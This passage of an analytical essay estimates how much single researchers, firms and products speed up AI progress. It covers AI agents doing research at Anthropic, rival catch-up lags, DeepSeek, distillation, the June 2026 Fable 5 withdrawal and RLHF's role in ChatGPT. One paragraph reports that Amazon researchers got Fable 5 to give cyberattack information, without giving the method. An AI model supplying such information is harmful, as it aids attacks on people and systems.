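return to research = *g*<sub>A</sub>/*g*<sub>R</sub> ≈ ln 3/ln 3 = 1

Research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. This estimate is very rough, because studies put the annual improvement in algorithms anywhere from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, that range implies that a 1% increase in effort makes algorithms about 0.4% to 2.1% more efficient.

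A return of one implies that the delay caused by a departure eventually stops growing. If the field permanently has 1% less research effort than it would have had, its algorithms end up about 1% less efficient. Efficiency triples every year, so the field can make up 1% in 3.3 days, and algorithmic progress is delayed by only that much even after many years. If the field instead lost 1% of every year, it would be more than a month behind after a decade. The delay stops growing because the ideas the missing researchers would have found are still there for their colleagues, and are easier to find than the ones those colleagues would otherwise have had to look for.

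### Whether computing can stand in for people

Whether a developer can make up for a missing researcher with more computing depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get two very different estimates of this elasticity from how AI companies changed their mix of labour and computing as computing became cheaper compared with wages.

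When Whitfill and Wu measure research computing directly, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58, which means that companies can easily use computing in place of people. When they instead count how many experiments that computing could run at the scale of the best current models, the estimate is −0.10. A true elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions. The estimates differ because experiments on each new generation of models take more computing, so a company with ten times the computing may not be able to run any more full-scale experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

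The answer also affects how many researchers the market replaces. A standard formula in labour economics says that an employer's demand for one kind of worker has an elasticity of

*d* = (1 − *k*)σ + *kη*

where *k* is that kind of worker's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution and *η* is how much the employer cuts back overall when its costs rise by 1%. The formula assumes that the employer can buy the other input, here computing, at a fixed price. If salaries are a third of costs and the research budget is fixed, so that *η* = 1, then σ = 2.58 gives *d* ≈ 2, and σ = 0 gives *d* ≈ 0.33. With *s* = 0.2, the number of researchers falls by 0.91 for each one who leaves in the first case and by 0.63 in the second.

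A larger drop in the number of researchers doesn't necessarily mean a larger drop in research. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, companies leave a vacated post empty because more chips can do much of the work. If research needs both researchers and experiments, the loss depends on which is scarce. Suppose each researcher needs the results of one large experiment a month, and a field of 5,000 researchers has enough chips for only 4,000 experiments a month. Losing one researcher then doesn't reduce the field's output. If there are enough chips for 6,000, losing one reduces output by 1/5,000.

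Salaries and chip prices were both high in 2026, which suggests that neither researchers nor chips were plentiful. This fits a value between the two estimates, in which case a researcher's departure would slow the field, but by less than her share of the workforce.

### When AI does the research

A company with too few researchers can now also use AI systems. Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 were giving whole files to coding agents, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's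 main research platform at any one time.

If Claude did that 26% of the work without human help, and the same were true across the field, people would do only 74% of the research, and the four minutes in the illustration would fall to three. But Anthropic said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. If AI instead speeds up every researcher by the same amount, one of 5,000 researchers still contributes 1/5,000 of the total. Without her, the field still loses four minutes of progress a year, though more progress now happens in each minute.

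The larger change is probably in how easily developers can replace a person who leaves. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will expand each leading developer's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. A developer that can start another thousand agents within an hour doesn't have to wait for new researchers to be trained. If this raises the elasticity of supply for a certain kind of research work from 0.2 to 3, the share of a person's contribution that is lost when they leave falls from 83% to 25%.

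Agents need chips, however. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a developer that makes up for a shortage of researchers with agents ends up short of chips instead. This also makes spare chips more useful to rivals. If *d* in the chip market rises from 1 to 3 while *s* stays at 0.2, other buyers take 94 of every 100 chips that a departing company gives up, instead of 83.

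Some evidence on how much research labour the agents supply comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results: Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounts for a tentatively estimated 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

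Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculates that a doubling would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, since computing power also contributes to progress. If output grows with the square root of labour, that would take four to nine times as much research labour. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives only about a threefold increase in labour at the start, so the evidence is consistent with a wide range of answers.

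Measures of output can exaggerate the gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, but in one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers only that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. Much of the extra code presumably wouldn't have been worth a person's time to write.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell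 how far the agents have replaced people or still depend on them.

Cotra compares her tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up as much by hiring any number of people. One person working ten times as fast avoids the duplicated work and waiting that come with ten people. If she is right, gaining or losing one ordinary researcher makes very little difference to a large developer.

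### The people who remain hard to replace

Automation affects some researchers much more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers have observed that agents can make real improvements but mostly find the easy ones. Agents can easily replace someone who spends her days making existing code run faster, but not someone who finds ideas that they can't.

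People who do what agents can't may even become harder to replace, because the tasks in a research project depend on each other. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including one week to decide what to try. If the person who decides leaves, and her replacement needs two weeks, the project takes 11 weeks, or 10% longer. Now suppose agents do the other nine weeks' work in one week. The project then takes two weeks with her and three without her, which is 50% longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this kind of dependence, but also assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. The scarcity of a particular human skill could therefore be temporary.

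Safety researchers face the same mixture of effects. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, but the share was 12% for research that AI carried out. The company says the true figures may be higher, because it classified work as capabilities research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. So agents already do some safety research, and people who run routine safety experiments may be no harder to replace than those who run routine capabilities experiments. Replacing them still depends on the company's willingness to devote computing to safety work, which customers may never ask for.

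AI that improves AI also creates a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, made research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain was only about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The survey figure is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation.

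Below the threshold, the loop increases a contribution's eventual effect on efficiency without increasing its effect on timing. In their model, a capability gain of one point corresponds to algorithms that are about 17% more efficient, so at 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency increases research effort by about 0.585%. With a return to research of one, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 2.4% more efficient, because 1/(1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.4. But the loop also speeds up everyone else's work, so the field needs less time to make a 2.4% gain, and the contribution moves the date no further than it would have without the loop.

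If AI takes over most of the remaining work, companies may employ far fewer human researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could then make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. The four-minute estimate would hardly apply to these people, because it is for one of thousands of people doing similar work. Agents could also replace the handful's labour without replacing their authority to decide what the agents work on.

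## How soon rivals reach the same result

A developer that loses a researcher may fill her post within a week but wait years for someone else to have the idea she would have had. To estimate that wait, we need to find cases in which two groups reached the same result and measure how much later the second group reached it. Sociologists of science have collected such cases for a century. Cases from AI have more precise dates but are harder to interpret, because the second group has usually learned something from the first.

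### Simultaneous discovery in science

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person appears to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

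We can't measure how common duplication is from a list of duplicated discoveries, because the list leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, as Michaël Bikard recalls in *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge).

Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If a problem needs fifty people working on it before two succeed, cutting the number to five could leave it unsolved for a long time. Merton also thought that one scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so losing one could have a similar effect to losing many of the fifty.

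More recent studies count duplicates among all the results in a field. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) covers structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database before publication, and it stays secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore identify cases where two teams had finished the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 of these races, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017.

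Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several other counts. The table lists them with Hill and Stein's figure and a figure for famous inventions, discussed below.

| Results studied | What counts as a duplicate | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Someone else publishes first | About 2.5% |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Another team finishes before either publishes | 5% |
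| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on who invented first | 0.02% |
| 190 famous inventions, 1800–1970 | A second inventor succeeds or comes close | 38% |

Bikard has also built a collection of 10,927 pairs of papers he calls idea twins, using a program that looks for papers other scientists repeatedly cite side by side. The collection is useful for studying why one twin succeeds and the other doesn't, but it can't show how common such twins are. As Clancy explains, the program can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations, among other conditions.

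*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined 190 inventions drawn from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions. It found several serious efforts or workable descriptions for 105 of them, and several successes or near-successes for 72. The rate of multiple invention should be higher for these than for an average patent, because they solved important problems, which attract more inventors. But the count doesn't measure how soon a second inventor would have reached the same result. It includes the transistor, for example, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, some twenty years before Bell Labs built one that worked.

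Clancy uses the rates for ordinary papers to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if a scientist dropped the project. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it in any year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will within twenty years. At 10% a year, which he considers possible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%.

His estimate for ordinary papers may be too pessimistic about rediscovery. He assumes that the 2% to 3% covers a whole year of work, but Hill and Stein count only rivals who finished within a few months of each other. Their 1,611 races amount to one for every 42 projects, or 2.4%. If that is the chance of a second team finishing within two to six months, and the rate stays constant, the annual chance is between 5% and 14%, and the chance that nobody else solves the structure within twenty years is between 5% and 38%. A constant rate is a simplification,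 because the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Someone else would have solved the popular structures quickly, while some of the obscure ones might have waited decades.

Even the higher rates are far too low to support the claim that rivals would reach the same result within months. For the average wait to be four months, the chance that someone else reaches the result within a year has to be about 95%. That is plausible for a larger version of a model that every frontier developer already plans to build, but much less so for an idea that only one group takes seriously. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them.

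Scientists also seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to publish first after the biologist had submitted a paper. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the database is about 3%. If AI researchers make the same mistake, their confidence that a rival was about to publish the same idea is weak evidence that one was. But they could also underestimate how close their rivals are, because AI companies keep much of their work secret.

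Counts of published duplicates understate how often rivals would reach the same result, while lists of famous simultaneous discoveries overstate it. Once a result is public, the people most likely to rediscover it read about it and work on something else, so the data omit many people who would have found it later. Hill and Stein avoid some of this bias because both teams in each pair they study had finished before either result came out.

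### How quickly AI companies catch up

Frontier developers often overtake each other within weeks. Epoch AI (2026) publishes release dates and scores on its Capabilities Index for most leading models. Based on these data, the table shows how long some leading models stayed ahead of every other company's.

| Leading model | First rival model to score higher | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 103 |
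| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | 14 |

Rivals reach the same result in seven weeks on average, though the order is uncertain in each case. For instance, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro, and each score is uncertain by about ten points.

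The shortest lags are good evidence that companies work in parallel. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have been well into building GPT-5.2 when Gemini 3 Pro came out 23 days before it. A lag of six months or a year is weaker evidence, because it leaves time to learn from the leader and copy what worked. But even the short lags measure only the last step of a long process. Both models relied on ideas that the companies had been taking from each other for years, and a company with a nearly finished model may release it early because a rival has just taken the lead.

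Rivals with less money take longer to catch up. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four. Tests of particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports lags of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months.

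The later figures come from different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag grew from three months to seven in a year. The rise from three months to four on the same index is small enough to be noise.

A lag can also be measured only for levels that followers have already reached. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But as yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60. Nobody could measure the lag behind Fable 5 until an open-weight model also scored 60. If progress at the frontier speeds up, the measured lag can stay the same while followers fall further behind in ability.

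Customers can't necessarily use models with similar test scores for the same work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, did almost no economically valuable work. They think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open-weight models took much longer to match closed ones in useful work than on tests.

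### Why a short lag can hide a large effect

As in the earlier example of the 3% saving, a rival may match a result quickly only because the leader showed that it could be done. Let *L* be the date when the leader reaches a result, *F* the date when the first follower reaches it, and *N* the date when that follower would have reached it if the leader had never done so. Then

lag = *F* − *L*

help = *N* − *F*

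speed-up = *N* − *L* = lag + help

The lag is the only one of the three that anyone can observe. In Hill and Stein's races, the second team finished without seeing the first team's structure, so the help was close to zero and the speed-up was about as long as the lag. At the other extreme is a company that does no research and only copies. It might be two months behind the leader, but without the leader it would never have reached the result at all. (If several companies could have got there, *N* is the earliest date on which any of them would have.)

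Anything that makes copying easier moves *F* closer to *L* without changing *N*, so the lag is shorter and the leader's counterfactual impact is larger. Suppose a rival would have needed 18 months to develop a method by itself. If the leader keeps the method secret and the rival takes a year to work it out from the product, the leader has saved the rival six months. If the leader publishes a paper and the rival needs only two months, the leader has saved it 16 months. The method first arrives 18 months early either way, but publication lets the rival use it ten months sooner.

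Hiring also helps rivals catch up. An engineer who changes employers can tell her new colleagues which experiments failed, and this may save them months of work that no published paper would have saved.

The same problem arises with old inventions. Potter notes that Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanizing rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made, so their discoveries were probably not independent. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race before finishing were more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own. These teams also took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost later, partly because they widened their projects to offer something new. A leader can therefore help a follower and slow it down at once. In AI, a leader may also slow its rivals by outbidding them for chips and researchers. If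 that slows them more than the leader's work helps them, the leader speeds up progress by less than the lag between its result and theirs.

Wars offer a rough way to observe *N*, because they stop rivals from learning from each other. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of their papers suggest that scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects, instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, though he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

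This suggests that help from other groups can save even very able people years of work. But the Diaconis story is one anecdote, and the arrival of Soviet mathematics didn't obviously transform American mathematics as a whole. AI companies are also much more alike than the two sides in the Cold War were. They compete for the same customers with similar hardware, and would probably diverge less if they stopped learning from each other.

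### How DeepSeek matched o1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a rival quickly matching a new kind of AI model. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to the description of an Epoch AI newsletter.

The lag depends on the starting date. The finished version of o1 came out on 5 December 2024, 46 days before R1. But the press had been reporting on OpenAI's reasoning work since November 2023, 14 months before R1, and a rival that took those reports seriously could have started then.

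DeepSeek published an important part of the method in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview. This was the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1. The algorithm has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that do better than the group's average. DeepSeek also reported that an early version of R1 learned to reason without any human-written examples, mostly from rewards for correct answers. This suggests that DeepSeek could have trained a reasoning model without o1.

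The timing suggests that o1 still helped rivals. OpenAI didn't publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it did publish charts showing that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. That was valuable to companies deciding how to use scarce computing. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later, Alibaba and Google followed within weeks, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released one on the same day as R1. If all these companies had been working independently, it would be odd for so many to release reasoning models in the four months after o1 and for none to do so in the four months before.

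R1 came out 130 days after o1. If DeepSeek would have released R1 two months later without o1, then o1 brought openly available reasoning models forward by two months, and the speed-up from OpenAI's work was about six months, which is the lag plus those two months. If DeepSeek would have needed another year, the speed-up was about 16 months. The lag is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which is right. The early algorithm is evidence for the lower figure and the cluster of releases is evidence for the higher one, so a speed-up of six months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

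There is also a dispute about whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models more directly. OpenAI said soon after R1's release that it had seen signs of this. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't included them on purpose.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is often much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, to teach six much smaller models to reason.

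On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

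People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Each side has an interest in its answer, since American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own research. DeepSeek's early work on reinforcement learning is some evidence that distillation was only one factor, because nobody can distil an algorithm from a model's answers.

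If the American official is right, Chinese companies would be much further behind without American models to learn from. Their short lag is then poor evidence that American companies as a group are replaceable. But this doesn't make any one American company hard to replace, because a follower can learn from whichever leading model it can access.

Suppose company A reaches a new level at the start of January, company B in the middle of February and company C at the end of March. A follower needs four months to match a model by distilling it, so it learns from A's model and finishes at the start of May. If A had never built its model, the follower would learn from B's and finish in the middle of June. If none of the three had built one, the follower would need 18 months from the start of January and finish in July of the following year. The three leaders together therefore bring the follower's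 finish forward by 14 months, but A's work makes only six weeks' difference when B and C are also building models.

A leader can also limit distillation by restricting who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Such restrictions might be one reason open-weight models are further behind in cyber capabilities than on Epoch AI's general index. Other possible reasons are that their developers have put less effort into cyber skills or that the tests are harder to prepare for. Comparing lags before and after a leader restricts access would test the effect of restrictions better than comparing lags between skills.

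### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order accidentally created a small test of what happens when a leading model becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then got the model to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack, and on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled the model for everyone that day. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

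If customers had moved to a rival during those 19 days, that would be evidence that other companies can quickly meet the demand for a withdrawn product. The most widely reported usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. In the first two weeks of June, four of its five most popular models were Chinese. Among its top 20, Chinese models processed twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as American ones. Sureka relays these figures from the Financial Times in *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI*.

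The two weeks of data show that many developers were already using Chinese models and could have sent them more work without much trouble. They don't show whether customers switched, because almost all of the period came before the withdrawal. The findings also may not apply to Anthropic's main customers, since large businesses often buy directly from an AI company or through a cloud company.

Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models, because revenue pays for research and cheap models bring in less of it per token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 87 cents per million tokens of output, about a sixtieth of Fable 5's price. If all the Chinese models had been sold at DeepSeek's price and all the American ones at Fable 5's, the Chinese models would have processed twice as many tokens for about a thirtieth of the revenue. The real difference in revenue was smaller, because most American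 models cost less than Fable 5.

A proper test would follow the same customers from early June to mid-July and separate those who moved to a rival from those who stayed with Anthropic. Staying was easy. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Customers had also had only three days to start relying on Fable 5, so many could go back to the model they had used the week before. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the following quarter, which suggests that few important customers left for good, but it is weak evidence of where they sent their work in the meantime.

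Even perfect usage data couldn't reveal an effect on research. The order cut off access to a model that Anthropic had already trained, so rivals still knew that such a model was possible, and Anthropic still knew how to build it. Nineteen days is also shorter than most of the lags between leading companies, and far too short for lost revenue to change chip orders, which companies place years ahead. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, but it must have been working on them long before the order.

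The order may have slowed some of Anthropic's own work, because it also covered the company's foreign employees. Any effect on other countries' research would take longer to appear. *Fable's Return and Fallout* suggests that governments now have a strong reason to fund their own models after watching Washington switch off a leading one. If they do, the 19-day withdrawal of one model could eventually bring new developers into the field.

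## Whether new AI products create the demand for the next ones

The elasticity calculations for departing researchers and cancelled chip orders hold demand fixed, so prices change but the amount that customers and investors would spend at each price does not. A striking new product can change that amount. If it persuades people that AI is worth more than they thought, they spend more on it, and rival developers compete for the extra money. That competition adds to the product's effect on the pace of AI instead of cancelling it.

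The size of a product's effect depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for another one striking enough to change people's minds about AI, just as the size of a research result's effect depends on how long it would have taken someone else to find it.

The best-documented dispute on this question is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and RLHF, the method used to train it. Safety researchers had developed RLHF, so if it made ChatGPT successful, safety work set off a large part of the AI boom. Christiano and Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued about this two months after the release in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

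### How RLHF began

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the actions they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements would cost too much. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that human feedback would be more persuasive.

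The first paper came out that year as joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, presented the method partly as a response to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. A person watches two clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

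*P* = e^*R*₁/(e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

The AI then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, while people keep comparing new clips. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did. With about an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify with a hand-written formula.

Other researchers had been training AI systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, though on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as making the approach work with deep learning. So the basic idea didn't depend on them, but it isn't clear who else was about to scale it up.

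Applying learning from human preferences to language took longer. An attempt in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to pursue because the language models of the time were too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that summer, built a larger team in 2018, which finished its first version a year later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote that learning rewards from language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe". They needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach a model to continue a text in a particular style. With 60,000 comparisons they trained models to summarize articles, but the models mostly copied whole sentences. People rated these summaries highly, perhaps because the raters relied on simple rules of thumb.

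Christiano wanted RLHF mainly as a first step towards harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected interesting results with fairly small models, but now says the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he thought. He finds this the most convincing argument that the early work achieved little, because safety researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF. The head start was therefore less useful than he had hoped, regardless of its effect on the pace of AI.

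### What RLHF added to GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might reply to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team turned it into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a stage called supervised training. The contractors then ranked answers from the resulting models, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

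In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required answering from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3.

Supervised training alone achieved part of this. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time. The formula for clips can turn both percentages into differences in score:

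ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

ln(0.734/0.266) ≈ 1.01

On this scale, the reinforcement learning stage accounts for 1.01/1.73, or nearly 60%, of the total improvement. The figure is rough. The same method would place GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in its prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, but Ouyang and colleagues rank it behind.

The usefulness to customers was deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some tasks caused by alignment training. If aligned models perform worse, people have a reason to use unaligned ones. Developers will therefore adopt a safety method willingly only if it leaves the product at least as good as before, and a method that makes the product much better will probably bring in more revenue too.

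Christiano's main evidence that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT is a comparison of two later OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on human-written answers and on model answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, with a reward model and PPO.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested an older and a newer GPT model on nine kinds of language task, such as finding names in a text or judging whether a review is positive. The newer model did about as well as the older one on most tasks and worse on two. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers more like a person's without giving the model much new knowledge.

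Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* found larger differences. When the two models classified 250 restaurant and shop reviews with no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate. With four examples, it was slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%. Reviewers preferred its explanations about 75% of the time, and it was much better at writing rhyming poems. Its answers were about 65% longer. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for this model, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

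The two sets of results are consistent. RLHF seems to have done little for developers who knew how to write a good prompt, but a lot for people who simply typed a request, as nearly all of ChatGPT's users would. Standard language tests also resemble only a small share of customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of them, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

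The comparison may still misstate what RLHF contributed. OpenAI could have changed other things between the two models, including the training data. Text-davinci-002 was also trained on answers that people rated highly, which some researchers count as a simple form of RLHF. If they are right, the comparison measures only what PPO and a reward model added to a cruder use of human ratings, and human feedback as a whole contributed more.

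*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler substitute for RLHF that trains a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as RLHF with PPO. But the paper came out six months after ChatGPT and built on earlier RLHF work, so it is weak evidence that developers would have had an equally good method in 2022 if nobody had worked on RLHF.

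### Why ChatGPT took off

Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact came from it. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for well over two years without nearly as much success. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over such output than supervised training could. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

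He also remembered people working on RLHF reassuring him that if it would remove an obstacle to selling AI, profit-seeking companies would already have been working on it. ChatGPT's success is evidence against this kind of reasoning, because OpenAI made one of the fastest-growing products in history with a method most of its competitors had neglected.

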